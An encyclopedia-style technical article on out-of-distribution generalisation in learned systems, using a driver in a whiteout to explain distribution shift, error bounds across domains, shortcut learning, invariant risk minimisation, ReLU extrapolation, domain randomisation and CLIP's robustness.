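# Out-of-distribution generalisation: how learned systems should behave in situations absent from their training

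## What makes a situation new to a learned system

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a learned system to perform well in situations that were absent or almost absent from its training. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers and the steering networks of automated cars are learned systems, and for present purposes a person who has learned to drive is one too. Engineers usually test such a system on examples that they kept back from training. Those examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a high score is good evidence of how the system will perform on similar examples, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on different ones.

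A driver, human or machine, who has learned only in clear weather may be caught in a whiteout, when wind lifts loose snow and within seconds hides the lane lines, the edge of the road and the other cars. The driver can repeat the learned habit of holding speed and following the lines, but that habit worked because the lines and the clear road ahead were visible, and now neither is. The driver can instead consider the habit's purpose, which was to arrive without hitting anyone. For the moment, that probably means slowing down, steering gently, switching on the lights and looking for a safe place to leave the road. Stopping in the lane may be worse than creeping forward, because the driver of a truck behind can't see either.

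The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which a system's training examples came. For this driver, it includes many sunny motorways, fewer overcast village streets and no blowing snow. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it never or almost never occurs in the training distribution. A distribution can shift without producing OOD situations. If the driver moves to a city where half the mornings are overcast instead of a tenth, the distribution has shifted, but no single morning is new.

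Usage in the literature is looser. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that researchers have no agreed, precise definition of OOD and often leave it implicit. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs from that of training, which would cover the overcast city. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining OOD by a difference in distribution and propose four narrower meanings instead. They worry that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

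A situation can also be effectively new to a system if it almost never appeared in training. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the data distribution hasn't shifted, because a finite training set barely represents them. Similarly, a driver from a region with one whiteout a decade is hardly better prepared than a driver from a region with none.

### Kinds of distribution shift

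A learned system receives an input x, such as a camera image, for which there is a right answer y, such as the correct steering angle or the name of the object ahead. Training examples follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the common kinds of distribution shift by which factor changes.

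In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for each input, p(y | x), does not. Nightfall is the standard example, because a bend in the road needs the same steering after dark but its image is different. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) measured the effect in simulation. A steering model trained only in clear conditions stayed almost exactly on its path in those conditions, on a highway and on arterial roads, but could not handle fog, night or low sun. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes of covariate shift, including a camera that starts to blur, more fog or rain than the designers allowed for, and biased sampling, which arises because some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Footage of driving in a whiteout is a likely example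 of data too dangerous to collect.

In label shift, the frequency of the answers, p(y), changes, while each answer keeps its usual appearance, p(x | y). Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that a company moves to a country with more pedestrians. People look the same in both countries, but a frame with an ambiguous shape is more likely to contain a pedestrian in the second. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a certain blurred upright shape appears in 40% of frames with a pedestrian ahead and in 10% of frames without one. If 1% of all frames contain a pedestrian, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.099), or about 4%, that a frame with this shape contains one. If 10% of all frames contain a pedestrian, that probability rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 31%. A detector that learned to ignore the shape in the first country would be dangerous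 in the second.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x), changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. A driver trained in France who crosses to England finds similar roads and cars but must now drive on the left. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* mentions an extreme case for a task with two possible answers, in which their probabilities are swapped and the answer the system learned to prefer becomes the less likely one. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers. The new rule has to come from outside the system, for example from a road sign.

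A new category of thing is different again, because the right answer may be missing from the system's list of possible answers. Tamang and colleagues use the example of a fox shown to a classifier that has only the labels "dog" and "cat". On the road it might be an overturned trailer or an animal the training images never contained. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that one cannot expect a classifier trained only on its own categories to identify such inputs. (Terminology is a nuisance here. Tamang and colleagues treat new categories as a form of concept shift, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with one.)

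Behaviour and events can be new, as well as objects. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reproduces a hierarchy of novelty drawn up by SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The hierarchy includes new behaviour and new goals in other agents, and new events that nobody intended. In a whiteout, for example, drivers ahead may stop in the middle of a motorway, which they almost never do in clear weather. Some driving tests now include novelty of this sort. The benchmark Fail2Drive, which *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses, tests driving systems on unseen objects and new arrangements of a scene.

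Real situations usually involve more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify an American car exported to Britain as covariate shift, because vehicles, weather and road layout all differ, but driving on the other side of the road is a concept shift. The whiteout also combines the two kinds. If x is the camera image, the white frame is a covariate shift. But the snow has also changed the tyres' grip, which the camera does not measure, so a stretch of road that looks much like one from training now needs earlier braking. The rule from image to action has therefore changed. If x also includes tyre grip, the rule stays the same, because it already specifies how early to brake at each level of grip. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that a concept can shift abruptly when an important unobserved feature changes.

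So the name of a shift depends partly on what the engineer chose to measure, and it can mislead. According to Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake in this area is to name a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable is stable. An engineer who classifies the whiteout as covariate shift, and therefore works only on the camera, has assumed that the ice makes no difference.

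### New to whom, and in what terms

Fog is out-of-distribution only for a system whose training did not include it. In the steering experiment of *Testing Between the Test Cases*, models whose training included fog, night and low sun drove in all of those conditions with almost no error. Every model faced the same weather, and only the training data differed. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) also treats novelty as specific to an agent, since an object may be new to one agent and not to another, depending on what each has learned.

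Whether a situation is new also depends on what the developers foresaw. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes system-centric generalisation, in which a system handles situations it has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, in which its developer had not encountered them either. For example, a self-driving car's network may never have processed a snowy image, but a programmer familiar with snow may have added a rule to slow down whenever the lane lines vanish. If the car slows in its first whiteout, it has shown only system-centric generalisation, because the programmer anticipated the problem. Slowing in snow gives little reason to expect the car to behave well in a situation the programmer did not foresee, such as a bridge that has begun to sway.

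Chollet also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new cases from a known distribution after sampling it densely, as when the clear-weather driver takes an unfamiliar road in clear weather. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A driver who gets off the road safely and must then keep the passengers warm until morning faces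 a problem of this kind.

Where a whiteout falls on this scale depends on the system's training. The driver in the example needs broad generalisation to handle one. If a manufacturer trained the system on ten thousand hours of whiteout driving, the next whiteout would require only local generalisation. The car would be safer in snow but no more flexible than before. Chollet distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence for this reason. With enough data, developers can make a system skilled at nearly any given task, and its skill then doesn't show how well it generalises.

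A system can also fail to learn what its developers intended, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic sign detector. The detector in a European car may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions for which engineers designed the car (its operational design domain). It may also fail on a rare European sign, which is inside those conditions, because few training images contain it. It may fail on another sign inside those conditions because of the training settings the engineers chose.

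The remaining dependence, on the features that describe the situation, is the easiest to overlook. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, make it precise. They compare the present state of the world, w, with every state in the system's past experience, using a measure of dissimilarity D that depends on the task. The state is new if even the closest past state is too far away:

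min over past states w′ of D(w′, w) > δ,

where δ is a threshold. They then apply the same test to what the sensors deliver, and the two results can disagree. Black ice that looks like a wet road is new in the world and not in the observation, which they call imperceptible novelty. Mud on the lens produces a strange image of an ordinary road, a "faux" novelty. In both cases the verdict rests on D, and D rests on somebody's choice of what to compare.

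Whether a situation is new to a learned system depends on what is compared. For a driving system trained only in clear weather, a whiteout looks very different from anything in its training when compared by pixels, but is close to what it has seen when compared by physical quantities. The car has the same mass, stopping still takes more distance at higher speed or with less grip, and two solid objects still cannot occupy the same stretch of road at once.

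An experiment in *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests how much the description of a situation can matter. It tested a simulated driving system in heavy fog, with and without thermal information added to its camera images, and did not retrain it. In the town where the system had trained, its success rate was 52.4% on camera images alone and 96.5% with the thermal information. In a town it had never driven in, the rates were 48.2% and 93.8%. Adding thermal information therefore raised the success rate by over 40 percentage points, while moving to the new town lowered it by fewer than five. However, the researchers developed the thermal method themselves and have yet to test it with real thermal sensors on real roads.

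Some new situations call for the same action as familiar ones. Boult and colleagues studied CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Their program chose each push by simulating what would follow, and they altered the world without updating the simulation. Within reasonable limits, wrong values for gravity or the length of the pole did not hurt its performance, because the push it predicted to be better usually still was. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, and did so more the further the force was from what the program assumed, because such a force changes which way the program should push. Similarly, a self-driving car should treat lane lines in an unfamiliar colour like any others, but it should drive differently in a whiteout.

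### Noticing, working out, acting and keeping the goal

A driver in a whiteout needs several abilities at once, and a system can have one without the others.

Zhao insists that detecting an unfamiliar situation is different from generalising to it. A medical classifier that declines to judge any image from a new scanner makes no errors on those images, but it is useless for them. Black ice shows the opposite failure, in which nothing in the camera image triggers the detector.

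Working out a response takes knowledge that applies beyond the training cases. The research on SAIL-ON starts from this idea. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) gives as its guiding hypothesis that an agent trained on the default version of a domain will probably fail at the more advanced novelties unless it retrains or has a deeper understanding of the domain's general principles. For the driver, those principles are the physics of stopping and how other blinded drivers are likely to act.

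Often that reasoning will not finish in time, or will leave several options equally well supported. The driver may know that the road has vanished but be unable to tell whether a truck is close behind. Acting safely while unsure is therefore a separate skill. It includes recognising when to hand control to a person or switch to a fallback, a simple action such as slowing down that the system uses when it has low confidence in its normal policy.

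A system could manage all of this and still pursue the wrong goal. In clear weather, "keep pace with the traffic" and "get everyone there unharmed" lead to nearly the same driving, so training may not reveal which goal a system has learned. In a whiteout the two goals require different driving, and a car with excellent radar and the wrong goal would use its skill to keep up its speed. AI safety researchers use the term inner alignment when discussing the gap between the goal developers intended and the goal training produced. The LessWrong page *distributional shifts* notes that they have applied the idea of distribution shift to this problem in particular.

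## Why success in training does not guarantee success elsewhere

To train a neural network, engineers adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its answers on the training examples are on average as good as they can make them. A loss function L scores each answer, with zero for a perfect one, and training searches for the rule f with the lowest average loss over the n examples:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

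This average is the empirical risk. Developers care about the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases the system will face in use, but they can't compute it because they don't have those cases yet. Tamang and colleagues give the standard reason for expecting that lowering the empirical risk will also lower the true risk. If the training examples come from the same distribution as the future cases, and there are enough of them, the empirical risk converges to the true risk.

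Testing a network on data kept back from training gives a strong guarantee about its performance on new data from the same source. Suppose a network decides from each camera frame whether to brake, and it is wrong on 2% of 10,000 clear-weather frames that engineers kept back from training. If those frames are independent draws, its error rate on further clear-weather frames is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. This calculation works for any network because it relies only on the number of errors and on the old and new frames coming from the same source. Frames of blowing snow come from a different source, so the 2% figure does not estimate the error rate on them.

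Rare situations barely affect the average error rate. If one frame in 100,000 showed a whiteout, a network could get every such frame wrong and its error rate would rise by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a developer can still promise when the two distributions differ. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now serves a new user, who mostly agrees with them about what spam is but receives different mail. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For a task with two possible answers, and leaving aside sampling error, their bound is

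target error ≤ source error + ½ · d + λ.

The source error is the rule's error rate on the training distribution. The divergence, d, measures how much the rate at which two rules disagree can differ between source and target inputs. The largest such difference, over all pairs of rules the learner might have chosen, is ½ · d. It can't exceed 1, since each rate lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single rule available to the learner achieves. If λ is large, none of those rules does well on both distributions.

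The proof compares the learned rule with the best joint rule, h\*. The learned rule's target error is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most ½ · d higher than their disagreement rate on source inputs. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors, because two rules can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

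With a source error of 0.02, a divergence of 0.6 and a λ of 0.05, the target error is at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37. A system that is wrong once in fifty cases in training could therefore be wrong in more than a third of cases elsewhere, though its error could also be much lower.

A developer can estimate d without labelled examples from the target by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier, from a suitable class, is wrong on a fraction e of an equal mixture, then ½ · d is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 35% gives the 0.30 used in the example, and guessing, with an error rate of 50%, gives zero. Estimating d from samples adds another term to the bound, and this term grows with the flexibility of the rules. Even for a very simple class, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each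 side, the term is about 0.2. For a large neural network, it would be much larger than all the other terms. The developer also cannot measure λ without labelled examples from the target.

In the whiteout, almost any classifier can tell a clear frame from a white one, so e is zero and ½ · d is 1. The bound then puts the target error below 1.07, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. This does not mean that the system will fail. Lane lines in an unfamiliar colour could make the two sets just as easy to tell apart without requiring different driving, and the bound would be just as loose for that harmless change as for the snow.

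One response is to train the network so that its internal representation of a frame no longer shows which set the frame came from. This lowers d, but Zhao warns that it may raise λ, because the network may need the same information to give the right answer. If the representation left out whether snow was falling, for example, the two kinds of frame would look alike, but the network would lose the best available cue for braking early.

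### Rules that agree in training and part in snow

If the class of rules contains the opposite of each of its rules, then when ½ · d reaches 1 it also contains pairs that agree on practically every training input and disagree on practically every new one. For the driver, "follow the lane lines" and "stay on the road" come close to being such a pair. In clear weather the lines run along the road, so both rules give the same steering on every frame. In a whiteout, a driver using the first rule has no lines to follow, or mistakes a ridge of drifted snow for one. The second rule still applies, though the driver needs other evidence to follow it, such as marker posts or the feel of the rumble strip. Both rules fit the clear-weather examples perfectly, and another million such examples would not settle which rule is right, a problem called underdetermination.

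Zhao gives a short proof that no learner, however clever, can avoid the problem. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in training but do occur in use, and let two worlds be identical outside A but have opposite right answers inside it. Training data from the two worlds are the same, so the learner produces the same rule in both, and on each input in A that rule is wrong in one of the two worlds. If A makes up 30% of cases in use, the rule's error must be at least 15% in one of the worlds. To do better, the learner needs some assumption about how A relates to the training inputs.

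In practice a network learns one of the rules that fit its training data, and often that rule is a shortcut, which relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

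They also give a small numerical model, which shows how much a learner can gain from a shortcut. It has a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an after-effect X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

X₁ itself also has variance σ². The variables have no names in the original, so suppose that X₁ is how icy the road is, Y is how much a driver should slow down, and X₂ is how many brake lights are visible ahead, all measured as departures from an ordinary day. The training data come from two places, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. Fitting a straight-line rule to the pooled data gives

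predicted Y = (1/16) · X₁ + (15/16) · X₂.

The fitted rule puts nearly all the weight on the brake lights, and its average squared error in training is 0.94, compared with 15 for a rule that uses the ice alone. If blowing snow hides the brake lights, so that their reading stays at the ordinary level of zero, the fitted rule produces only a sixteenth of the slowing that the ice requires. Nothing went wrong in training. The brake lights were the better predictor there, so any method that chooses rules by their average training error will favour ones that rely on them.

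Shortcuts also leave gaps in the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that if camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features never occur, and the network's answers for those combinations depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

### What networks output far from their training examples

The training data leave open what a network will output for unfamiliar inputs, but its architecture and training method determine it. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that its inputs fall into finitely many regions, and within each region the output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the output changes at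 a constant rate.

Xu and colleagues found that the straight-line behaviour begins much sooner than this argument requires. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and examined the predictions along lines from the origin. A straight line fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit) almost immediately outside the training range. Their proof covers only two-layer networks with infinite width and infinitesimally small training steps, but their experiments showed the same pattern at other depths and widths.

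Braking distance on a given surface, for example, grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed makes it four times as long. If a network learned this relation up to some speed and then continued in a straight line at the slope it had reached, it would predict only three times the distance at double that speed, and the car would begin to brake too late. An engineer could largely remove the problem by supplying the square of the speed as an input, because braking distance is proportional to it. Xu and colleagues generalise this remedy by proposing to build the task's known non-linear steps into the network or its inputs. They prove that this works in a simplified case and support it with experiments on tasks such as finding shortest paths and predicting the motion of several bodies under mutual forces. They also prove that, under the same idealised conditions, a two-layer network will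 learn a truly linear relation everywhere if it has enough training data and the data extend in all directions. When they held one input constant in training, or kept some inputs always positive, the errors outside the training range became much larger.

Straight-line growth can make a classifier extremely confident about inputs far from its training data. A classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the gaps between them. If the gaps grow in proportion to the input, the largest probability approaches 1 as the input grows. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, under a very mild condition on the network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some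 category as close to 100% as desired. They tested this with random noise, which belongs to no category. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, multiplying the noise by 8.1 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the typical factor was 1.5.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so real images can't grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues say their theorem does not directly apply to real images. Within those limits, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite behaviour. Across eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For an ordinary classifier, this is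 the frequency of each category in training, which usually means low confidence.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" proposes that a trained layer responds strongly to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed internal constants (the biases) determine the output. In the paper's experiments, those constants alone produced something close to the best single answer to give for every input.

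The findings that confidence grows and that it shrinks on unfamiliar inputs are compatible, because the first concerns an input's size and the second its direction. The theory in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* mainly concerns networks without biases, in which doubling the input doubles the output, and it restricts inputs to a maximum size. Suppose such a network, choosing between two categories, gives a familiar image a score gap of 6, which is a confidence of 99.8%. An unfamiliar image of the same size might give a gap of 0.6 and a confidence of 65%. Multiplying every value in the unfamiliar image by ten raises its gap to 6 and its confidence to 99.8%. The straight-line result describes this growth in scores and is the better guide for inputs with no natural maximum, such as speed or distance. The drift to a constant is the better guide for a camera image that is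 blurred, noisy or in an unusual style.

Even for images, the drift is only a tendency, and it may leave a network overconfident. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained had an average confidence of 95% on ordinary test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which none of its categories was right. That fall is consistent with the drift, but 80% is still far too high. When they cut every pixel of the enlarged noise images back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. At the typical factor of 8.1, that procedure would push nearly nine-tenths of the colour values to full brightness, so many of these images must have been mostly white. They were tiny pictures, not road scenes, but the result is a reason to doubt that a white frame will reliably make a network unsure. Kang and colleagues themselves found exceptions to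 the drift, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

When a network's outputs do drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, that constant may be unsafe. A network trained to set a car's speed by minimising squared error against human drivers would drift towards the average speed in its training data. If the data came from sunny motorways, that speed would be far too fast for a whiteout. Changing the training objective can change the constant. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain. As the images became less like the training data, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier never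 did.

### Searching for rules that hold everywhere

A more direct way to combat shortcuts is to exploit their tendency to vary from place to place. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, but they have the shape of a cow in both. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that standard practice loses this information, because engineers pool their data and shuffle them before training. They propose a method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in which engineers keep the data from each set of conditions apart, as separate environments, and look for a rule that is right for the same reason in all of them.

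IRM splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final step w, which turns the features into an answer. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), such that in every training environment no other final step would do better than w on top of Φ.

In the example of ice and brake lights, a rule based on ice alone passes this test because its best coefficient is 1 in both places, while a rule based on brake lights alone fails because its best coefficient is 0.952 in one place and 0.976 in the other. A rule that always gives the same answer may also pass, so the objective also penalises high loss.

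Solving the problem exactly would mean solving a second optimisation inside the first, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + κ · (slope of Rᵉ when one rescales the answer)² ].

If scaling all the answers up or down slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the rule is not the best for that environment and the penalty is positive. The number κ sets the penalty's weight.

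Simpler ideas fail on the same example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard technical conditions, minimising the loss in the worst environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training losses, and every such average favours the brake lights. Requiring the features to have the same distribution everywhere would rule out the ice, the feature worth keeping, because some places are icier than others.

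In the example, IRM's robustness requires dropping the brake lights, which raises the average squared error in training from 0.94 to 15. A developer who is sure that the brake lights will stay visible should keep them. IRM helps only if the future will differ from the past in the way that the differences among training environments suggest.

The same assumption is IRM's greatest weakness. If the lane lines are visible in every environment, from French motorways at noon to German villages at dusk, then "follow the lane lines" passes the test as well as "stay on the road" does. Only an environment where the lines are worn away, or where roadworks have left old lines leading into a barrier, would distinguish the two rules. The mathematical guarantee is also narrow. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem covers only linear models trained in sufficiently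 diverse environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM favours a rule that generalises worse than another invariant one. It adds that a rule that is invariant in the full distributions may not look invariant in finite samples. In the brake-light example, the only evidence against the shortcut is the difference between coefficients of 0.952 and 0.976, which a small sample could easily obscure.

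Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, then tested whether such methods help in practice. They built a common set of image tests called DomainBed and found in 2020 that ordinary training matched the specialised methods when tuned as carefully. Zhao concludes from DomainBed and WILDS, a similar collection, that the coverage of the data, equal effort at tuning and the way developers choose among finished models can matter as much as the algorithm. Choosing among models is hard when a developer has no examples from the new conditions on which to compare them. The DomainBed result doesn't refute the idea of invariance, but it does mean that a new method has to beat a well-tuned ordinary network before anyone should credit its theory. Poor coverage of the data is a separate problem, and broader training is the obvious remedy.

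Recent work keeps this diagnosis but relaxes some of the requirements. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) still starts from the observation that minimising training error leads a system to use every available correlation, including spurious ones. It contrasts probability, which is a property of a single distribution, with invariance, which holds across several. For example, to become convinced that Berlin is the capital of France, a person would have to hear it from friends, teachers, newspapers and encyclopedias, not just often from one of them.

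*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) presents a method that needs only the order in which the data arrived. The data need not be sorted into environments, which is hard when conditions change gradually, as daylight does. A detector processes the network's internal features in order and bets that the data are changing. If its winnings pass 100, say, a shift is likely, because this happens at most 1% of the time with unchanging data. Training then penalises the network for features on which the detector wins. In the main illustration, a robot learns from demonstrations on a table whose colour changes slightly after each third of the data. The detector picks up the change in features from ordinary training, but not in features from the new method, which no longer encode the colour. Majumdar reports that the method helps in numerical experiments and in a simulated robot task where the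 colours later change much more.

The method still relies on the training data containing a mild form of the later shift. For example, it needs data from drives in which flurries half-covered the lane lines, not just from drives in sunshine. Zhao describes another recent approach, testable learning, which works within this limit. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, and it must either produce a rule with low error in those conditions or reject the new inputs as too different.

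## Broader training and where it stops helping

The most direct remedy for failure in new conditions is to train the system in more conditions, so that fewer are new. Broader training also makes the system rely less on shortcuts such as following the lane lines. But whiteouts are rare and dangerous to film, and a developer has no obvious way to tell when the training is broad enough.

### Varying a simulator

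A simulator can produce dangerous situations safely, but no simulator looks or behaves quite like the world, and a network may learn to depend on the simulator's peculiarities. To get around this, engineers use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's lighting, textures and other details at random, so widely that the real world is like one more variant. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It then located real objects with an accuracy of 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid them, and a robot could use it to pick objects out of clutter.

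*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the method as a formula. Let x stand for the properties that matter, such as an object's position, and e for those that don't, such as its texture. The simulator turns both into an image o(x, e), and training looks for the rule f that will

minimise Eₑ Eₓ [ L(f(o(x, e)), y) ],

where L is again the loss and E means an average over random draws. If the right answer y does not depend on e, the network gains nothing by attending to texture, and training pushes it towards answers that ignore it.

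The method therefore depends on correctly judging which properties are relevant to what the system is learning. The thickness of falling snow might be irrelevant to where the road goes, but it is highly relevant to how fast the car should drive. An engineer who varied the snow at random and kept the target speed the same would teach the car to drive as fast in a whiteout as in clear weather.

The range of variation also has to include real conditions. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually begin by building a simulator close to the physical system and calibrating it, so that the randomised versions can cover what happens in the world. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes refinements such as randomising the physics as well as the images, using real data to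 adjust the range, and making the simulated environments gradually harder. Car companies simulate rare road events for similar reasons. In all these methods, somebody still decides which properties can vary. A simulator without blowing snow, for example, won't produce a whiteout however much its other settings vary.

### Training on the web

Developers can also gather varied data instead of generating it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training moves the representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It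 can therefore sort images into categories for which it had no specific training, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

Tests of distribution shift usually start with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compare a model's accuracy there with its accuracy on shifted versions, which include sketches, artworks and household objects seen from odd angles. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between the two by up to 75%. They reasoned that a model that has not trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns that hold only there.

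Better models tend to do better on every test, so researchers subtract that effect. For a model f, its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same acc₁. CLIP scored well on this measure too.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear which one explained its success. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its variety, the captions, the phrases used at test time and the training objective. In one experiment, they recovered the original web text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on the photographs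 with that text and others on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The two kinds of model were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping varied images and removing nearly all the language. They trained a model on about 15 million varied photographs without text, then on category labels that a simple word search found in the captions of about a ninth of them. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with all their captions. They conclude that image variety explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making varied images easy to collect. Earlier studies had found that more data from the same distribution raises accuracy but not effective robustness, so dataset size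 alone does not explain CLIP's robustness.

These conclusions have limits. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments of Fang and colleagues used models with low accuracy. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except under natural shifts, which arise from ordinary variation in the world rather than deliberate alteration of the images. A whiteout is natural, but it washes out an image much as an artificial corruption does, so it is hard to say which finding applies. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust, though they keep a significant part of their advantage.

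### How much of it was new to CLIP?

If the web contains plenty of sketches, a test on sketches may not be out-of-distribution for CLIP. Outsiders could not check this directly because OpenAI did not release the training data, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. Researchers therefore trained their own CLIP models on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the images in a standard test set of sketches. A model trained on LAION did better on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly classifying 69% of those with a duplicate there but 35% of those with no close counterpart. The researchers then removed every training image that was more like a test sketch than anything in ImageNet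 was, 8.3 million in total, and trained again. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%.

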